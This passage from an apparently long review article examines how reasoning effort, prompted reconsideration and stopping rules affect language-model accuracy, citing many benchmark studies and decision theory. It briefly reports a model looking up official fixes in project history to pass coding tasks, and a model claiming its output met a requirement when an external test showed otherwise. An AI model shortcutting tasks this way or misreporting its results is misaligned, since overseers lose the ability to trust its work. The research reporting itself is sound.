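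With 2,048 people and a somewhat different presentation, GPT-5.4 improved from 67.0% with no thinking to 94.0% at high effort. When the researchers reworded some statements without changing their meaning ("Bob is behind Amy"), it scored 67.5% with no thinking, 53.0% at low effort and 65.0% at high. Guessing would score 50% on these questions. At high effort, the model wrote more than 16,000 tokens per question but did no better than with no thinking.

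The thermal task is the closest of the five to real research, and more thinking helped there because models discovered that something was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of the relevant runs at its default effort and in 92% at extra-high effort, where it wrote about 13 times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 improved nearly as much at their highest settings.

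Older and open-weight models did not improve at higher thinking settings. Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as many tokens with thinking on, but its scores did not detectably improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B didn't improve either, but they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as many tokens at their higher settings, which hardly tested longer reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, almost as many as Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, yet only 38% of the true values fell inside its ranges.

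CaveBench gives the clearest case of the same change in effort helping one model and hurting another. On 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's correct answers rose from 119 to 148, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 31 to 16. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. Sol must have corrected at least 29 of the 81 answers it got wrong at low effort, a correction rate of at least 36%. Gemini must have lost at least 15 of the 31 answers it got right at low effort, a damage rate of at least 48%.

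The effect also varied by apparatus. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on a set of driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a device that reveals stress through coloured patterns. Each apparatus had ten questions, so the rise of six correct answers is hard to attribute to chance, but the fall of two could be chance.

### What higher effort changes

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels for eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science questions and two sets of programming tasks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks in a computer terminal at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

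Such losses can occur by chance, even if extra thinking does no damage. If a model has an even chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve the task at low effort and fail at high effort a quarter of the time. In the main experiment, the researchers ran each programming task only once per level. When they ran another programming benchmark four times, they found reversals at about the rate expected by chance. Their results therefore support the conclusion that a model doesn't reliably solve at a higher setting the tasks it solved at a lower one, but they don't show that particular tasks become harder when the model thinks more. The same caution applies to any correction or damage rate calculated from single runs.

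In one benchmark, some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from the model looking up the answer. The history of each software project contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Models also checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed, but these checks could miss important errors. On a DNA sequence design task, GPT-5.6 Sol's low-effort run passed. In its highest-effort run, the model reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the external test found that it did not.

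### Why longer reasoning can lower accuracy

Gema's traces suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use irrelevant material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested this by running the same benchmarks with and without distractors and ranking five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading documents added, longer answers were less accurate on all of them, so the distractors evidently changed how length relates to accuracy. But the model chose the lengths, so the experiment can't show whether long reasoning led to distraction or resulted from it. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy when the researchers raised its reasoning budget is stronger evidence that long reasoning leads to distraction.

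A model may also recognise a familiar puzzle and solve that instead of the question it was given. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble famous paradoxes but have trivial answers. One describes a room with a certain number of people and a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox and began the standard calculation.

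Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, presumably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. This suggests that irrelevant text is not the only reason models get such questions wrong. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse with larger budgets, but o3's accuracy stayed about the same across its shorter and longer answers.

Another explanation is that each step of reasoning carries some risk of error, and the errors accumulate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must keep exact track of a changing arrangement. They assume that the risk of error grows with each step, and show that the chance of a faultless trace of *m* steps is then at most

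exp(−*m*ε₀ − *gm*(*m* + 1)/2),

where ε₀ is the starting risk and *g* is the increase per step. For GPT-4o, their fitted values correspond to a starting risk of 2% and an increase of 0.1 points per step. The formula then gives 78% for ten steps and 34% for 30, the same as the model's measured accuracy. They fitted the values to these data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the risk had stayed at 2%, about 55% of 30-step traces would have been faultless.

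They also found that models that could hand the steps to a computer program solved 76–94% of the puzzles, compared with 17–42% for models that reasoned in text, which suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps exactly. But prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points. Step errors therefore better explain why long problems are difficult than why extra thinking would make an answer worse. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model uses additional steps to correct an error it notices.

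More thinking cannot supply evidence that a model failed to take in. Rodríguez Salgado tested this by giving models the correct maze as a text grid instead of a picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 6% to 80%, and that of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31% to 90%, so both could usually find a path once they had the right grid. Low-effort thinking had not helped Sonnet when it misread the picture. It solved six mazes without thinking and two with it, too few for the difference to mean much.

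Tasks that require repeated looking lead to the same conclusion. With no thinking, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% whether or not it was given the image. Extra-high effort raised its accuracy to 10.6% but multiplied its cost per question nearly a hundredfold. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. When models could write programs to crop and measure the images, GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. The programs gave the models new measurements to reason about, but the models often failed to notice when a program had misread the image.

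Lin and colleagues suggest a related reason for the losses on CaveBench. A model that thinks longer may notice more details of an image and misinterpret some of them. They did not test this explanation.

Some losses occur because the model runs out of tokens before it finishes answering. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly worse on the thermal tasks at maximum effort than at its default, but 60 of its 66 maximum-effort runs had reached the researchers' token limit. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to submit an answer in 33 of 198 runs at maximum effort. When Weston and colleagues repeated those 33 runs with twice the limit, it submitted answers in 22 of them, and the share of true values inside its ranges rose from 93% to 99%. Jiang and Zhai found that Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered every ordering question it finished in the original wording, but it ran out of tokens on the others, so its overall accuracy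 on those questions was only 87.0%. A larger token budget would probably have fixed most of these failures, unlike those caused by distraction or a misread image.

### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation harms people's performance. Step-by-step reasoning made models substantially worse at three of them: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. A general impression that is hard to put into words helps with all three.

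The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, on the grammar task, but some of it may come from differences between the models compared, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly. On the other three tasks, deliberation didn't consistently hurt models' performance as it does people's. One of these tasks strains people's working memory, which is much less of a limit for a model with the whole problem in its context. Human results therefore help identify tasks where deliberation may hurt models, but only when the reason people fail also applies to models.

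The models in that study are now old, and more recent experiments have found smaller and less regular effects on other tasks where a quick answer might do. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests simple operations on letters, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher without thinking when it had one worked example, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. The suggested explanation is that reasoning made the format of Qwen's answers less consistent. If so, some of the drop in its score may be due to formatting rather than wrong answers.

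On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, thinking helped models recognise what a speaker meant by a remark, where the literal reading is usually wrong. It hurt their performance on some puzzles about everyday physics and the scope of a word, where the first answer was sometimes right.

On questions about what other people know or believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers. The length itself probably caused some of the errors, because limiting the models' thinking tokens reduced the problem. The correlation alone would not have shown this, since confusing questions may also take longer. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason before matching their conclusion to an option helped as well.

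### Which tasks gain and which lose

Thinking helps most when a problem requires several steps, the prompt contains everything needed to take them, and the model can write down its progress. Mazes and long orderings meet all three conditions for a model that can read them. In the thermal tasks, the prompt doesn't contain everything needed because the simulator is wrong, but models could run experiments and compare the results. Thinking longer helped the newer models use those results to find the fault.

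The benefit of longer thinking also depends on how much room a model has to improve. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* compares effort levels on choosing the right meaning of a word in context. GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% at its lowest setting to 84.3%, while GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% to 95.6% and Grok 4.3 slipped from 93.1% to 92.9%. This roughly fits the break-even arithmetic, in which a higher initial accuracy makes a net gain harder to achieve. Gemini's losses on CaveBench show that low initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain, because a model that misreads the evidence can correct very few of its many errors.

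Longer thinking is more likely to reduce accuracy when the answer is simple but the prompt suggests a complicated one, as in the apple-and-orange question. It is also likely to do so when the prompt does not determine an answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models that answered directly recognised 77.1% of such questions as undetermined. When told to reason at increasing length, they recognised 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and finally 62.1%. The same instructions changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on comparable questions that did have an answer. A model told to keep reasoning about an unanswerable question seems more likely to convince itself that it has found an answer.

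Most of that fall came with the first request to reason, just as most of GPT-5.5's gain in the mazes came with the first step up from no thinking. Comparing no thinking with a little thinking is therefore a poor guide to what happens between high and maximum effort. In the thermal tasks, by contrast, most of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement came between high and extra-high effort, where its typical output grew from about 5,100 tokens to 47,000, so a developer who stopped testing at high effort would have missed most of the improvement.

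## Asking a model to reconsider its answer

Researchers can also let a model finish a response, take the answer at the end as its initial answer, and then ask it to reconsider. Because the first response is complete, this method resembles an exam candidate's review more closely than cutting a trace short or changing the reasoning effort does.

### Early failures and later gains

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that language models often failed to improve on reasoning problems when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) points out that some of those gains depended on feedback based on the correct answers. If such feedback makes a model review only its wrong answers, the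 model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy cannot fall.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) showed that models can learn to correct themselves if training rewards them for it. A model trained this way may reason better, or it may only have learned to write in a reflective way. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) argues that researchers still need to distinguish between these possibilities.

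More recent results depend heavily on the task. Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to review their answers without giving them new information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no questions about short passages, in 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model in that study, the effect of reconsidering depended heavily on initial accuracy. On both the arithmetic and the causal questions, the model corrected about 27% of its errors and changed about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. On the causal questions, 64% of its initial answers were right, and it corrected 213 wrong answers and spoiled 49 right ones, which raised its accuracy by 7.3 points. On the arithmetic questions, 92% were right, and it corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, which lowered its accuracy slightly.

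Stav and colleagues compared tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. In the task that is easiest to check, the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Such a combination is hard to find but simple to check. The table also includes multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The changes are shares of all questions.

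| Task | Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logical formulas | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
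| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

None of the five models tested changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the logical formulas. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three-quarters. Haiku was probably guessing both at first and when asked to reconsider. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose.

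The errors that stronger models still make may also be harder for them to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The suggested explanation is that weaker models make more of the shallow mistakes that a second look can catch.

### Spontaneous changes of approach

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" and change their approach, which many people take as a sign of insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for these shifts in more than a million reasoning traces. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, and trained the smallest Qwen model also on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car. They collected answers at regular points during training and used GPT-4o to classify whether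 each trace contained a shift. A trace counted only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of plan, such as a new method.

About 6% of traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. That comparison exaggerates the relative difference, because more than 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When the researchers controlled for which problem the model was solving, the gap shrank to about eight points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not reliable after the same adjustment.

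The eight-point gap makes a sudden change of approach a poor sign that the answer is right. Mathematics traces with a shift were also less accurate in the larger Qwen and Llama models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and shifts did not become more helpful as training went on. But the lower accuracy does not show that changing approach causes errors. A model may change approach because its attempt has already gone wrong, just as an early mistake can make an answer longer.

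The researchers also searched for a stricter kind of "aha" moment, in which a model that had repeatedly failed a problem, and had rarely changed its approach to it, did better when it changed approach. Fewer than 1% of the mathematics cases they checked qualified.

Two features of the set-up limit these results. The crossword instructions required the model to write, whenever a check failed, that it needed to reconsider, so the shifts were not entirely spontaneous. The mathematics instructions capped each response at 750 tokens, while many reasoning traces in other studies run to thousands, so a model that changed course late had little room to finish.

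### A prompted second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted the change themselves. The model answered each problem once, then again under the same settings with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The correction and damage rates in the table follow from their published counts.

| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Correction rate | Damage rate |
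|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 | 23,500 | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 5,380 | 5,004 | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 2,156 | 1,309 | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 27,106 | 36,439 | 22% | 37% |

In the smallest model's mathematics answers, good changes outnumbered bad ones by 2.15 to 1. Students in the psychology and medical course exams had almost the same ratio, but the similarity means little. The model corrected wrong answers and made right ones wrong at nearly the same rate. It made more good changes than bad only because it began with about two wrong answers for every right one. The students in Hardy's first experiment, by contrast, gained because they were much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong.

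If the model kept the same two rates on a test where 80% of its first answers were right, bad changes would outnumber good ones by about four to one. The students also chose which answers to change, whereas the researchers put all of the model's answers through a second pass. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is also far smaller than the leading models.

Answering again under the same settings, with no cue, should produce about equal numbers of good and bad changes, because a fresh answer is as likely to be right as the first. The crossword results roughly fit this pattern, but the smallest model's mathematics results do not, so something about the second pass evidently helped there.

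The reason for the improvement is unclear. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro write that they queried the model again with the cue appended, but not whether the prompt still contained the first answer. If it did, the model could build on its earlier work; otherwise, the words "step by step" may simply have produced a better fresh attempt. A control in which the model answered again without the cue would have helped to separate these explanations, but they report none. The same cue lowered Llama's accuracy by about four points, so it does not reliably help.

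*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) did compare fresh attempts with repairs, though on programming tasks, giving small code models up to eight tries at each. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters succeeded six to seven percentage points less often when they could see their own failed program than when they started afresh. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable difference. Giving the models the results of running their program helped no more than placebo feedback.

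In the mathematics experiment, the second pass helped more when the model had been uncertain the first time. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when the model spreads its probability over many. They averaged it over each response. In the most uncertain fifth of the smallest model's mathematics answers, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1%. In the rest, it rose from 35.9% to 41.8%.

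Part of the reason is that about 80% of the uncertain answers were wrong, so there was more to correct. Chance may also have contributed, since some uncertain responses were probably unlucky attempts at problems the model could often solve. A fresh attempt at those would tend to do better even without a request to reconsider, so a control without the cue would have helped here too.

Their other analyses of uncertainty do not all agree. After they adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty had almost no relationship with second-pass accuracy in either Qwen model and a slightly negative one in Llama. But in a smaller test of three alternative cues, higher uncertainty went with much better odds of a correct second answer. Uncertainty seems to identify answers that are likely to be wrong, but it is less clear whether it also identifies the ones a model can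 fix. This matters for any rule that uses uncertainty to trigger a review.

### Visible answers and opposing advice

How a model responds when asked to reconsider may depend on whether it can see its first answer and whether anyone contradicts that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied these two factors separately in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers recorded its choice and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options.

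The researchers then asked Gemma again, sometimes adding advice from another model whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. Some prompts included Gemma's first answer, and others replaced it with "xx". The replacement hid the answer completely because a language model in this set-up has only the text in its prompt, whereas a person would remember their choice.

When Gemma could see its initial answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer. Opposing advice led it to change 39% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones. Some of this difference is random variation, because a model that cannot see its initial answer has to answer the question again. But seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

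Gemma did not simply copy the answer it was shown. On a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, which were right. The stated source of the answer also mattered. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer to a latitude question came from a different model, it changed its choice about as often as when the answer was hidden.

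Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and the adviser is right with probability *q*. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence in the first answer should become

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

On a two-option question, a model should switch its answer only if the accuracy of the opposing adviser is higher than the model's own confidence. For example, a model that is 80% confident and receives opposing advice from an adviser that is 70% accurate should end up 63% confident and keep its answer.

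When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as the rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.6 times as large as prescribed would leave Gemma 37% confident, so it would switch. Gemma even gave weight to advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. It switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

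Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight when its answer was visible, but seeing that answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this, so on average it ended slightly overconfident. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview, the one early reasoning model in the main comparisons, also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible, but the researchers could not obtain its confidence.

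The researchers invented the adviser and made its advice contradict Gemma's first answer, whether or not that answer was right. Gemma got about three-quarters of the latitude questions right, so the opposing advice was wrong about three-quarters of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt gave for the adviser. If Gemma switched 85 of 100 hidden answers and only 25 had been wrong, it must have changed at least 60 right answers to wrong ones and corrected at most 25.

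Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too readily to opposing advice. They doubt that a general wish to please explains the whole pattern, because such a wish should also have inflated the effect of supporting advice.

### Mistakes that survive reflection

A model can describe a rule correctly and still break it again. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem that were not already in existing tests of this kind. Only 59 of 256 first attempts were valid. The models then explained what was wrong with each failed question, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

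This improvement is weak evidence about revision in general. Three of the eight models had also judged which questions failed, and only those questions got another try, so no right answer could become wrong. Retrying without reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice.

When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt 85% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 75% because a few kinds of failure were so common, so the excess is real but modest. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, claiming it was absent from the existing tests. The riddle is a standard item, and on its second attempt the model submitted it again with the same justification.

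In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted text into a model's reasoning and let it continue, to test how well it recovered from mistakes. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. The reasoning models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

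The larger models almost always recognised reasoning about an unrelated question when asked to judge it separately, but they usually carried on with it when it appeared as their own. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original level. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the largest model and found that in 29 it had stopped to re-evaluate at least once, but had checked its work on the wrong problem without noticing the mix-up.

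Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text was a wrong solution or a full-length solution to the altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Because the inserted text was always unhelpful, the experiment measured only recovery, not how often the same phrase would lead a model to abandon sound reasoning.

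Larger models did not reliably do better. When a short passage about an unrelated question was inserted, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma preferred its own answers. The models here may have shown a similar preference, since the inserted text looked like their own work, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### What a reversal means

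A reversal deserves most trust when the model identifies a specific error that somebody can check. The logical formulas come closest to this, because a model can test its old and new answers against the same formula. Models almost always kept their right answers to those problems after review. When checking is harder, a model's claim to have found an error is weaker evidence. The model that miscounted the bricks also had a reason for changing its answer, but the reason was false. Of the kinds of text in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models were worst at recognising wrong solutions to the right question.

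A model asked to review an answer sometimes solves the problem again instead of checking the answer for errors. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes cases in which a stronger model ignored a weaker model's draft in this way, which corrected some wrong answers and replaced some right ones with wrong ones. A reversal of this kind is a disagreement between two attempts, so an overseer should favour whichever model is more often right on such questions.

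New evidence can justify a reversal even if the model's first answer was reasonable at the time. The evidence should be strong enough to outweigh the model's earlier confidence, but the Bayesian comparison suggests that models may switch on evidence that is too weak. An overseer therefore needs to examine the evidence, such as a search result or the output of a calculation, rather than infer its strength from the reversal.

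Pressure alone adds no information about the question, so a reversal under pressure is a poor reason to distrust the first answer. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to review the same initial answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more right-to-wrong changes than wrong-to-right ones. None of these experiments involved a user who kept insisting, which could have a stronger effect.

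If a model changes nearly every answer when asked to reconsider, a change provides almost no information about the answer it replaced. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. Asking the question again with the first answer hidden and no hint of disagreement may be more informative. Under those conditions, Gemma changed its answer more often when it had been less confident.

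## Rules for when to stop or switch

Anyone who reconsiders an answer has to decide when to stop and whether to accept a new one. In decision theory, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. If the same held for thinking, longer deliberation might waste time but would never make answers worse on average.

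### Free evidence and further thought

Good considered an agent that must choose an act *j* without knowing which hypothesis *Hᵢ* is true. Write *uᵢⱼ* for the utility of act *j* if *Hᵢ* is true. An agent that acts at once can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*)*uᵢⱼ*.

If it first makes an observation with possible results *Eₖ*, it can expect

Σₖ *P*(*Eₖ*) maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*|*Eₖ*)*uᵢⱼ*.

The second quantity is at least as large as the first. After any result, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without it, and sometimes it will find a better one. The two are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result.

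Suppose a reasoner is 70% sure of its answer to a two-option question and can consult a free adviser. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the reasoner should follow the advice, which raises its accuracy to 80%. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the reasoner should keep its own answer, because following the advice would lower its accuracy from 70% to 60%. Gemma made this kind of mistake by often switching when it received weak opposing advice, and Good's proof does not rule out such mistakes.

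Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the assumptions behind the proof. The observation must take no money or time, cause no missed opportunities, and have no effect on the events that decide whether an act succeeds. The agent must maximise expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and know in advance that it will do both. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, since any single piece of evidence can mislead.

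Some philosophers think the assumptions fail more often than they seem to. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose one hand can point in any of 60 directions. A quick glance narrows its position to three neighbouring values. If the hand is at 53, these are 52, 53 and 54. Two of them are even, so the evidence favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?" The same thing happens at every position, so somebody about to bet on that question would do better not to look. The case depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, but Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also rejects the theorem as a general rule.

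Good's proof does not directly apply to further thought, because it assumes an ideal reasoner that has already worked out everything that follows from its evidence and so would gain nothing by thinking. Real reasoners can gain a great deal from further thought. When a model carries out a calculation for the first time, the result works much like an observation, and the model should weight it by how reliable its calculations are.

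But a model can also write more without computing anything new. It may try the same method again, which can correct a chance error but tends to repeat a systematic one. Or it may write a justification to fit an answer and then treat it as support. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by John Geanakoplos showing that free information can do harm when people take signals at face value, forget things or think wishfully. The model that miscounted the bricks did something similar when it relied on an observation it had made up.

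### When to continue

*Rational metareasoning* is the study of how to choose what to think about. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea that a computation's value is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses. A reasoner should stop when no available computation has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language models.

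For a single answer, write *p* for the chance that the answer the model would give now is right, and *q* for the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. If a right answer is worth *V* and the extra thinking costs *K*, the model should continue while

*V*(*q* − *p*) > *K*.

*q* already includes the risk that more thinking will spoil a right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth $10, and more thinking costs 10 cents, corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

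| Chance right now | Chance right after more thinking | Value of the change | Value minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.0% | +$0.20 | +$0.10 | Continue |
| 84% | 84.6% | +$0.06 | −$0.04 | Stop |
| 90% | 88.5% | −$0.15 | −$0.25 | Stop |

The model should stop at both 84% and 90%. At 84%, stopping saves money but gives up a little accuracy, so the model should continue instead if a right answer were worth $100. At 90%, stopping saves money and also protects accuracy, so the model should stop even if a right answer were worth $100 or thinking were free. Models may not adjust for the value of a right answer on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models respond only weakly to point values when they divide a token budget among questions.

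The hard part is estimating *p* and *q*. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show why a rule needs both. Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second. A monitor that forecasts only whether the final answer will be right would treat them alike. Watching that forecast for a decline wouldn't help, because an accurate forecast already accounts for any harm from further reasoning and so doesn't drift up or down on average.

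The current answer alone can be just as misleading. At 90 points where a small reasoning model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction that gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right 32.2% of the time. But when the model kept thinking, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. It may have recovered because its earlier, sound reasoning was still in the trace.

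According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable, and working it out can take more computation than it saves. Practical rules therefore rely on approximations. A common one is to continue only if one more step would help. This tends to stop deliberation too early, according to *Selecting Computations* (2012), because changing a decision often takes several steps.

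### How much perfect stopping could gain

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a model loses a right answer by continuing. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In 379 traces, a forced answer was right within the first 2,048 tokens. They returned to the first right answer in each of these traces and let the model continue from there four times, regardless of how the original trace had ended. This avoided selecting only traces already known to fail.

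Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems on which the model was unreliable. In the 12 cases where the original trace ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% in the other cases.

They then replayed stopping rules on traces they had set aside, 110 from this model and 80 from a 7-billion-parameter version. The token counts include the tokens used to force answers along the way.

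| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full budget | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Stop at the best point, using the answer key | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Stop when a trained monitor predicts harm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote among the trace's forced answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Stop when successive forced answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

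Even a rule with access to the answer key gained only about two points, or two traces in each set. None of the 44 usable versions tested on the smaller model both raised accuracy and reduced tokens.

This gain is much smaller than the 20 to 33 points Caldarella and colleagues calculated for stopping at the first correct cut on their text-only tests. The difference probably has more to do with how often the researchers forced an answer than with difficulty. A cut at every line break catches many brief guesses that a check every 512 tokens misses. Zhou and colleagues found seven losses in 240 traces when they checked every 256 tokens, and five when they checked every 512. Difficulty does not seem to explain the difference, because the 1.5B model lost an early right answer in only 3.8% of traces on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems where it finished with 48.8% right.

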